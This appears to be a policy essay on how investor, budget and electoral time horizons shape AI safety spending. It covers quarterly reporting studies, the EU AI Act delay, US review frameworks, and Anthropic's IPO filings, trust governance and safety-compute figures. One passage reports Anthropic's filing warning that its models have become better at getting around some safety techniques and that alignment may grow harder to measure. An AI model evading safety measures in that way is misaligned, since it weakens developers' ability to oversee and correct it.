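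Share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments, which also suggests that investors are patient. Froot, Perold and Stein (1992) explain in *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* that even a shareholder who sells next week can gain from a project that pays off in ten years, because the price rises as soon as investors learn of the project. But the price rises early only if investors hear the news and believe it. Stein's earlier model shows why these price rises do not prove that companies invest enough. If managers approve only projects with very high returns, investors will welcome the news that a project has been approved.

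Studies comparing investment by listed and private companies have produced conflicting results. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, found that listed American companies invest less than similar private ones and respond less to new opportunities. The difference was largest in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings. Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021), in *Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms*, used tax returns and found that listed companies invest more, especially in research. Listed and private companies differ in many ways besides short-term pressure, and the result seems to depend on which companies the researchers compare and what they count as investment.

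Young technology companies are the clearest counterexample to short-term pressure, since investors have funded some of them through years of losses. Stein argues that investors put little weight on a start-up's current profits because those profits are a poor guide to what it will earn once it has a product. In the table above, this moves a company from the right-hand column to the left. The protection may end once the company becomes profitable, as a money manager joked to Stein.

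Investors who tolerate losses may still be impatient about other things. Aghion and Stein (2008) analyse companies that can devote their effort either to growth or to profit margins, and investors who sometimes value one more than the other. Investors who reward growth may accept the cost of a large safety team but object to a six-month delay in releasing a product. Pressure on a fast-growing AI developer might therefore affect testing time and release dates more than safety budgets, an effect that studies measuring only spending would miss.

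### The American plan for half-yearly reports

In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones. *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* (Atkins, 2026) presents the plan as a way to persuade more companies to go public and stay public. According to a summary by CCMR (2026), a research group on financial regulation, the SEC also argues that compulsory quarterly reports lead managers to focus on short-term results. FCLTGlobal (2026), which promotes long-term investing, supports the plan on similar grounds.

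The SEC's plan for semi-annual reporting was still a proposal on 24 November 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton published *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026). In it, a group of business professors argue that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms. If the SEC adopts the plan before the end of the year, companies whose financial year ends in December could first switch in early 2027, according to Debevoise's *Breaking the Quarterly Cycle* (2026).

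A count by the accounting professor Tzachi Zach, reported in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*, found that 99.5 percent of more than 170,000 original letters to the SEC opposed its plan to let companies file fewer reports. SEC chair Paul Atkins replied that many of the writers had misunderstood the rule, which only gives companies a choice, according to Governance Intelligence's *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins* (2026). The letter writers are not a random sample, but companies that need these investors' money may still consider their views.

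The British experience suggests that few large companies would switch to semiannual reporting and that investment would change little. Companies that switched could still publish quarterly results in press releases, as Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* notes, and investors might keep judging them every three months. McGee reported that JPMorgan Chase broadly supported semiannual reporting before the SEC published its proposal, but said it would keep giving investors quarterly guidance.

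Companies that want to report less often also face a first-mover disadvantage. A strategist at the investment firm WisdomTree told McGee that investors would consider selling their shares in any established company that made the change. Investors may suspect that a company has bad news to hide if it starts reporting less often than its rivals. They would not have this reason for suspicion if every company switched on the same date, but the SEC has left the choice to each company. Neither the British change of 2014 nor the American plan can therefore show what would happen if a whole industry moved to a longer reporting period together, which is the case that matters most for a common horizon.

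In a survey published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026), 85 percent of investors said that executives' pay and incentives matter significantly more for long-term decisions than how often companies report. Investors have an interest in keeping quarterly reports, but the studies of pay support their view. Meanwhile, in November 2026, the SEC proposed to reduce what companies must disclose about executive pay (Law360, *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*).

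### Injuries, faulty products and pollution

Research and equipment mostly benefit the company that pays for them, whereas safety spending also protects other people, so a manager under short-term pressure has even less reason to keep it. Studies of workplace injuries give some support for this.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, combined injury records from individual American workplaces with analysts' profit forecasts. Injury rates were higher at companies that met or barely beat the forecast than at companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. Companies that only just reach a forecast are the most likely to have made a special effort to do so. These companies also had heavier workloads for their employees and unusually low discretionary spending, which suggests how the effort could have caused injuries. Some other difference between the companies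 could explain part of the pattern.

A shortage of money seems to have a similar effect. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injuries rose when companies had more debt or their cash fell, and fell when cash unexpectedly improved. Injuries also substantially reduced the value of the company, so saving money on safety often didn't benefit even the shareholders. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with heavy debts had more frequent and more serious product recalls.

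Leaving the stock market may improve workplace safety. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates fell substantially, and stayed lower, after private equity funds bought listed American companies. Buyouts usually add debt, which should have made injuries more common. Relief from quarterly scrutiny may explain the decline, but the new owners may instead have managed the workplaces better.

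Pollution resembles the risks of AI more closely because most of its victims have no connection with the company. Thomas, Yao and colleagues (2022) found in *Meet, Beat, and Pollute* that companies that met or just beat profit forecasts released more toxic chemicals, which they attribute to cuts in pollution control.

All of these harms are common enough for researchers to count, and companies often pay for them within a few years through insurance, recalls or fines. A catastrophe caused by AI might never happen, and a company that neglected the risk could report good results at every review until the catastrophe happened. Researchers could not detect such neglect by comparing accident rates, so the injury studies may understate the problem for the rarest and most serious dangers.

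Caskey and Ozel found that the link between profit targets and injuries was weaker where a company's insurance premiums responded more to injury claims. Managers seem to protect safety better when neglecting it soon costs them money, even if their time horizons stay short. For AI, an insurer or regulator would have to charge developers for weak precautions before any disaster occurred, based on tests and near misses. A shared review date could serve this purpose if developers that fell short had to pay then.

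## Studies of governments' horizons, and the deadlines they set for AI

A government, unlike a company, can make every developer in its territory pay for safety from the same day. But governments have time horizons of their own. Elected officials face voters every few years, legislatures usually vote money one year at a time, and a new government can cancel what the last one started. A rule that costs money now and prevents harm in ten years has to survive those elections, budget votes and changes of government.

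### What American voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters reward a president's party for preventing harm. They combined results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in about 3,000 counties. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood barriers and hurricane planning.

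When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness had no measurable effect on votes. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

The neglected spending, on disaster preparedness, was the better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. The single-cycle estimate is rough, with a margin of error running from under $2 to about $13.

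The study gives reasons to doubt that impatience explains why voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness. Relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief over the previous three years. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term won none, so longer terms of office would not obviously help. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, and ignored grants to local governments for jobs like clearing debris. A rule that makes an AI disaster less likely would give individuals no direct payment, and voters would not see the disaster it prevented.

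A disaster can make prevention popular for a while. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and other flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their main concern. The federal government had begun improving the levees after a hurricane in 1965 and planned to finish in 1978. It postponed completion to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still incomplete when Katrina struck in 2005.

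### When governments do pay early

Governments sometimes impose costs early. *Governing for the Long Term* (Jacobs, 2011) compares pension reforms in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, where politicians could raise contributions now or leave a larger bill for later. Jacobs argues that politicians choose the early cost when they feel safe enough at the next election, believe the later gains are real, and can overcome opposition from the groups that would have to pay.

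Canada met all three conditions in 1997. Actuaries had warned that pension contributions would have to exceed 14 percent of covered earnings by 2030, and the federal and provincial governments agreed to raise them from about 6 percent to 9.9 percent by 2003. The federal government faced a divided opposition, and it shared the blame with the provinces because they had made the decision together.

The second condition looks hardest to meet for AI. Pension actuaries can count the people who will retire in 2030, whereas experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much a given safety measure would help. The third is also difficult, because a few large companies would bear most of the cost of safety measures and can lobby against them. Jacobs draws on a small number of cases from one field, so the three conditions are useful as a checklist but not well tested.

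### What a benefit in ten years is worth

Officials who assess a policy usually apply a standard discount rate, which determines how much weight they give to future costs and benefits. In 2003 the British Treasury set its rate at 3.5 percent a year after inflation. About one percentage point of this allows for the chance that some catastrophe will make the benefits irrelevant. American guidance from the same year told agencies to assess regulations at both 3 and 7 percent. The Biden administration replaced these with a single rate of 2 percent in 2023, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the old guidance.

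| Annual discount rate | Where it comes from | Value today of 100 in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | US, 2023 guidance | 82 |
| 3% | US, 2003 guidance, lower rate | 74 |
| 3.5% | UK, standard rate | 71 |
| 7% | US, 2003 guidance, higher rate | 51 |
| 12.2% | Average return that large US companies required in the survey by Poterba and Summers | 32 |

On paper, governments are far more patient than companies. A safety measure that costs 60 today and saves 100 in ten years would be worthwhile at every government discount rate here except 7 percent, but it would fail badly at the companies' rate.

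These rates may not matter much in practice. Healy and Malhotra's estimate that a dollar of preparedness is worth $15 assumes a discount rate of 4 percent. By their formula, it would still be worth about $11 at 7 percent and about $3.50 at 25 percent, so no plausible discount rate explains why the government spent so little on preparedness.

The budget process is probably a bigger obstacle. The Congressional Budget Office usually estimates what a bill will cost over ten years, so a saving in year eleven does not appear. Congress also votes on most agencies' funding every year, so an office for testing AI models can have a five-year plan but funding for only the first year.

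### Europe's moving deadline

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages. Bans on a few uses of AI applied from February 2025, and duties for companies that develop general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, applied from August 2025. Most of the remaining rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, including strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess loans.

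In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules, which were due to apply in less than nine months, on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, 2025). One reason, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was that the technical standards companies needed to put the legal requirements into practice were late. The delay became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, sixteen months later than the original, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

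Left-wing and Green members of the European Parliament complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", while liberal and right-wing groups thought the changes did too little to simplify the law, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

A postponement like this penalizes companies that prepare on time. Suppose a company wastes 2 by preparing early if the date moves, and loses 8 by being unprepared if the date holds. It should then prepare unless it thinks the chance of a postponement is above 80 percent. Once the Commission had asked for a delay, many managers could reasonably have thought so. Expecting a delay can also make one more likely, because a government has more reason to move a deadline that few companies are ready to meet.

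The law also mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates from its requirements, unless their design changes significantly. This kind of deadline rewards companies for releasing before it, rather than setting an earliest date for release.

For developers of frontier models, though, the important dates did not change. ComplexDiscovery points out that the general date of 2 August 2026 stayed in place, including for the full enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for general-purpose models. The office can now fine a developer of such models up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The amendment also expanded the office's enforcement role and banned some further uses of AI, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The delay therefore shows that a statutory date can slip when compliance depends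 on unfinished standards, but it is much weaker evidence of whether governments will enforce deadlines for frontier safety.

### State laws with short lead times

The wait was much shorter for California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within fifteen days.

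The deadline did not change, probably because the law required little that was new. Several large developers had already published similar plans under a voluntary accord, and none had to wait for a standards body. The penalties, at up to $1 million per violation, are also small for a company that spends billions on computing power.

New York set 1 January 2027 as the start date for its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. Colorado's legislature first moved the start date of its 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination from February to June 2026. The US Department of Justice later joined a lawsuit against that law by the AI company xAI (Pillsbury, 2026). The same analysis mentions a draft federal bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. Developers in the United States therefore can't be sure which state deadlines Congress and the courts will leave in place.

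### The American review of up to 30 days

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets deadlines for government agencies but not for companies. The agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". A developer that gives partners a preview first could therefore release the model to the public well after the review ends, although news reports usually describe the period as 30 days before public release.

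A May draft had allowed 90 days for review, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. Trump called off the signing of that draft on 21 May, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that nothing should get in the way of that lead (Newsday, 2026). This is a country's version of the fear of moving first, and it coincided with a two-thirds cut in the review period.

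A White House official told Semafor that the agencies had finished on time (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Officials briefed a group of large companies three days after the 1 August deadline, but they did not publish the framework. In September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued for information about it, as *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers.

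Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, citing people whom officials had briefed. The framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files private. During the review, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model. That restriction could matter more than the delay to sales, because developers use their newest models to write code and do research. But officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release, by which time staff may have used them for months.

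Thirty days is short compared with the delays in Gan's model of the AI race. If every lab in Gan's main scenario took one month longer to get through the dangerous period, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent. A review that only holds up the release, while work on the next model continues, would not reduce the probability even that much, so its value has to come from the problems the government finds and the developer then fixes.

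The framework also gives developers little assurance about what their rivals are doing. Companies that missed the briefing may not opt in because they know too little about the framework, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. A developer that accepts the review cannot easily check who else has, and in Fudenberg and Koh's models such secrecy makes it harder for developers to keep to a slower pace.

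The government had meanwhile shown that it could delay releases without any framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models, which returned nearly three weeks later, on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI, at the government's request, launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and it got permission for a broad launch twelve days later, on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, recounts these events and calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only. The think tank opposes the administration on many issues, but its account of OpenAI's launch rests on the company's own statements. Officials decided on each company's delay separately, which is far from applying a common rule.

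### Slow laws and fast models

A requirement that names particular tests or techniques can easily be out of date before anybody has to meet it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the new date holds, the act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. In the two years between the act's entry into force and the original high-risk deadline, OpenAI alone went from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6.

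SB 53 partly avoids this problem. Every large developer has the same start date, but each writes its own safety plan and has to review it yearly, so the plans can change with the models. But one developer's plan may be much weaker than another's, and a rival may spend less on safety despite having the same start date.

A law is slow, but it also covers developers who would never have signed an agreement. In the opening example, a board that judges results at two years rejected the safety programme because its total was −24 even with every rival taking part. A private plan would work only if that board became willing to wait longer. A legal fine of more than 24 that was certain to come within the two years would change the board's decision without making it more patient. By this measure, a fine set as a share of worldwide turnover is a much more serious threat than a fine of $1 million.

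European rules cover foreign companies only if they offer their models in the EU. A developer can release a model elsewhere first, and the rules don't slow a rival that stays out of Europe altogether.

### Promises that outlast an election

Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. This has limited effect on the June order because the order never had Congress's backing. The president can revoke it at any time, but Congress could overturn it against the president's wishes only with two-thirds of both houses. The new majority can hold hearings, demand the secret framework and refuse funding, and the order is explicitly subject to "the availability of appropriations".

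The change of president in January 2029 is a greater threat. President Biden's order on AI, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked it on the first day of his new term. Companies were due to start complying with the Biden administration's rule on exports of AI chips and model files on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule. A five-year promise made in January 2027 would run through two congressional elections and at least one change of president, so a developer would be unwise to base a five-year safety budget on an executive order.

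A statute would be more credible than an executive order. Just Security argues that a compulsory permit system would need one anyway, since the president could not lawfully create it by order alone. Divided government makes such a law harder to pass, because a Democratic Congress would need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. But if one passed, it would have supporters in both parties and so be harder to repeal, which would make a long-term promise more believable.

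Major changes to Canada's pension plan need the consent of two-thirds of the provinces with two-thirds of the population, so one new government cannot undo the reform. Congress could get part of the same protection by funding a testing agency for several years at a time, and by keeping existing safety duties in force until it agrees on replacements, as in Harstad's design for climate agreements.

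Even so, the Commission, the Parliament and the member states all had to consent to the European delay, and they did so in only about eight months. A rule that nobody can change quickly will also be a poor fit for AI models, which change quickly. Legislators could reduce this conflict by fixing the dates, duties and penalties in the statute and letting a technical agency update the tests.

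## Company documents: the horizons AI developers work to

An AI developer that promised to run a safety programme until 2031 would have to fit it around the deadlines it already has. Investors judge its results every few months, rivals release new models, and suppliers hold it to multi-year contracts for chips and power. A common horizon would add another deadline without removing any of these. Developers also differ in who judges them and where their money comes from.

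| Developer | Who judges its results | Main sources of money | Published share of research computing that goes to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Shareholders, quarterly after its listing in November 2026 | Customers, share sales, its own suppliers | About 6%, for one week in July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Private investors, mostly when it raises money | Customers, private investors | None |
| Google | Shareholders of its parent, Alphabet, quarterly | Advertising, cloud services | None |
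| Meta | Shareholders, quarterly | Advertising | None |
| Alibaba | Shareholders, quarterly | Online retail, cloud services | None |

Quarterly results probably put less pressure on an AI laboratory inside a large, profitable company. Google, Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba earn most of their money from other businesses, so a late model might barely change their results. Google also designs its own chips and runs its own cloud. Pejic (2026) considers this a major financial advantage in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*. Still, Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

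OpenAI is still private, but its quarterly results are already compared with Anthropic's. Press reports put its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, against Anthropic's $17 billion, and Pejic calculates that its operating losses were 24 times Anthropic's, which would make them about $14 billion. The two companies' accounting differs. A company that loses this much has to keep persuading investors to fund it, so its most important deadline may be when it next needs money. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing. Pejic argues that Anthropic's debut has made a good price for OpenAI less likely, but Anthropic's shares rose by about a third in the week before 1 December, so it seems early to draw conclusions from them.

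### Short deadlines inside long contracts

Anthropic's listing produced the most detailed public account of any AI developer's finances. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company has signed contracts worth about $895.4 billion over the next two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. One agreement commits it to spending more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Signing such contracts shows that Anthropic is planning far ahead.

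But the contracts also make it more urgent to increase sales. Phillips (2026) reports in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part* that about half of the money is due before the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, whereas Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion. A company with a twenty-year planning horizon can therefore still have very little patience about next year's revenue.

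Some of Anthropic's funding may have the same effect. According to documents attached to the filing, Google, which is both a supplier and a rival, can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If a delay for safety testing caused Anthropic to miss a target, Google could decide to withhold money Anthropic was counting on.

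The same documents show 9 percent interest on $42 billion of notes that finance chips from Broadcom. That is three times the discount rate in Gan's main scenario, but rivalry would explain most of the race even at 9 percent. One loan does not reveal a company's discount rate, though, and shareholders probably want a higher return than lenders.

Chip contracts also affect when a safety programme could start. Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). In the third quarter it needed more than it had booked and spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity, at much higher prices. This was one of the main reasons it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. A developer that had to expand its safety research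 at short notice would likewise have to pay more or take chips from other work. If developers agreed on a start date 18 months ahead, they could book the extra capacity at ordinary prices.

Model releases set the shortest deadline. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to models that compared badly with those of OpenAI and others, although seasonal demand may also have contributed. If that is right, a weaker model slows a developer's revenue growth within about a quarter, while the safety programme in the opening example takes three and a half years to pay for itself.

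Within about two weeks in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned that AI was advancing too fast, released their most powerful models yet and filed to go public. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, finds the contrast between their warnings and their actions obvious. The warnings may still have been sincere, since the labs in Gan's model race even though they know exactly how dangerous it is.

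### What Anthropic has told investors about safety

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the SEC on 17 November. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

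This duty lets directors accept a cost for the sake of safety, but it does not set the size of the cost or a date for judging the result. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) reports experts' view that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Anthropic has begun to judge itself once a year. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses its progress towards five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with comments from the trust that oversees the company. The yearly period is clear, but Anthropic chose the goals and wrote the assessment.

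Anthropic was franker with investors about danger than most companies are. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that it may become less able to measure whether they are aligned, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend. It warned too that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Insurers could still charge developers in advance for failures that insurers can afford to cover, but they are unlikely to do so for the worst ones.

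Anthropic told investors that its assessments may lead it to postpone a model's release, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use, but it did not promise to slow down alone. In Mowshowitz's reading of the October version, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will adopt the rest of its pacing plans only if the whole industry does. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic plays down how much it would give up for safety. The company claims it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, the activity that a pacing agreement would limit.

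Companies write these warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they list what might happen and reveal little about what managers plan to do. If Anthropic delays a model, shareholders can no longer claim that nobody warned them. But it has not told them how long a delay it would accept or how much revenue it would give up.

### Who could insist on a delay

Anthropic's main protection against short-term pressure is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees hold no shares in the company, and they include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The trust owns one special share that lets it choose directors but pays nothing.

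It is not entirely clear how many directors the trust controls. Anthropic describes the directors linked to the trust's share as a majority of the board. According to Ortutay, the trust elects three of the seven by itself, and the other shareholders elect three more. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes for those three seats. The trust nominates the seventh director, but it needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, reports that the trust elected four of the seven directors before the listing, so its formal control of the board has weakened.

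The trust also cannot run the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with a decision would have to remove directors, and might not be able to remove a majority. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Sharma (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that outside shareholders can enforce the trust's terms in court only if they hold at least 10 percent of a defined group of voting shares for a year beforehand and throughout the case.

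The trustees have one power that bears directly on first-mover disadvantage. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and another senior official normally decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks well enough. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers are creating the same risks anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. The trustees, who hold no shares in the company, can therefore refuse to accept that argument. Whether they ever would is unknown, and before the listing they served terms of only one year, so the other trustees could soon replace one who refused.

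Sharma suggests that every board should test whether its company could afford a 90-day delay. As a rough estimate, 90 days of computing bills would cost Anthropic about $26 billion if it pays them evenly until 2030. Phillips puts its cash and short-term investments at roughly $200 billion after the listing, and it would keep selling its existing models during a delay. If a delay had held third-quarter sales at the second quarter's level, Anthropic would have lost about $5.4 billion in sales.

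Anthropic could probably survive a 90-day delay without running out of money. The greater danger is that investors would treat slower growth as a sign of lasting weakness, as they do in Stein's model. The founders' votes protect against a hostile takeover, but the share price would still matter to the company, which may have to sell more shares to pay for computing, and to employees who own shares. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but they still have an incentive to keep the share price high because that would let them give away more.

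### What shareholders expect next

According to Phillips, shareholders will want Anthropic to stop needing constant funding from investors and suppliers. Its sales would have to rise a lot just to cover its computing bills, before it earned any profit. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put increasing pressure on the company's unusual governance.

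Gadinis also expects a benefit, because investors will ask more questions and Anthropic will want to win their trust by answering. This could help safety if investors ask about it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, is more worried about competition from Chinese models with fewer restrictions. She told Ortutay that American companies might "rethink some of those guardrails".

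These are all predictions. Anthropic has been publicly listed for only a few weeks and has not yet published results for a quarter that ended after its listing. Nobody can say yet whether the listing has changed its spending on safety, and research on quarterly reporting at other companies is too mixed to predict whether it will.

### The one published figure for safety

Anyone checking later whether Anthropic has changed how much computing it gives to safety would need an earlier figure for comparison. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, provides one. It estimates that safety work used about 6 percent of the company's research and development computing between 13 and 20 July, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports. In Gan's model, racing labs give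 safety 5 percent of all their computing power, which is about 9 percent of what they use for research. Anthropic therefore gave safety a smaller share of its research computing than Gan's racing labs do, unless the two figures count different things.

A project that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety, product development or both. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a standard definition that would still work if companies relabelled their projects to get around it. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. A developer that wanted to look careful would prefer a narrower definition, even if it missed some capability research.

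One week is also a short sample. Suppose safety uses 6 units of computing out of 100. If a large training run ends and the total drops to 80, the safety share rises to 7.5 percent without any additional safety work. The share can mislead over longer periods too. If Anthropic doubled its research computing and the safety share fell from 6 to 4 percent, it would be doing a third more safety work, but its caution and its knowledge of what the faster research might produce may not have kept pace. An agreement would have to specify whether developers owe a share of their computing or an absolute amount.

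OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba have published no comparable figure. There is also no common measure of how many people each developer employs on safety or how many days it tests a model before release. A common horizon would need a common starting measurement as well as common dates, because without one a reviewer in 2031 could not tell which developers had kept a promise to spend more.

OpenAI's history shows why promises need such a measurement. In July 2023 it promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a four-year project on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the project's team in May 2024, less than a year later. Outsiders had no published accounts from which to calculate how much of that computing power the team received.

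In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Without audits, a company could do prohibited research on chips that nobody monitors. Audited reports would also help investors recognise safety spending, but they would not capture the time staff spend thinking about a problem, or delay, which reduces a developer's sales without necessarily using any computing power.

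### How much change fits into two years

Even with good figures, developers would struggle to choose a period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed employees and examined internal data.

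The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were 1.3 or 3, and it gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. The table shows what these figures would mean for a safety commitment if the pace stayed constant.

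| Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Earlier progress that fits into a two-year commitment | Commitment that spans as much progress as two years did |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.6 years | 18 months |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 2.8 years | 17 months |
| 2 times | 4 years | 12 months |
| 3 times | 6 years | 8 months |

The pace may not stay constant. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and better AI could speed up research further. If the pace started at twice the earlier rate and doubled every year, a two-year commitment would span almost nine years of progress at the earlier rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that simply extending a compounding trend would bring superintelligence within a year. But such trends can end abruptly when something else, such as chip supply, becomes the limit.

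Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it adds that much of the removed evidence could support more than one interpretation. The estimate is still the best available for any developer, but it covers one company and tasks with clear instructions, which may be easier for AI than the judgement that much research requires.

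Fast progress could remove the benefit of a longer evaluation horizon. Suppose new kinds of AI system make the methods of the safety programme in the opening example useless after three years. The programme would then return only 32 on its cost of 40, a net loss of 8, however long the board was willing to wait.

Faster research could also make safety work cheaper. If AI systems helped finish the programme in two quarters instead of four, at the same cost per quarter, it would cost 20 and return 40 by the end of the third year. Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research", but also that misaligned models could undermine that work. The gain therefore depends partly on solving the problem the programme is meant to address.

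### Reviews that come too late

Rapid progress also creates a problem for fixed review dates. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering the models it had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date the report covered. At twice the earlier pace, those sixteen weeks contained about as much progress as thirty-two weeks used to.

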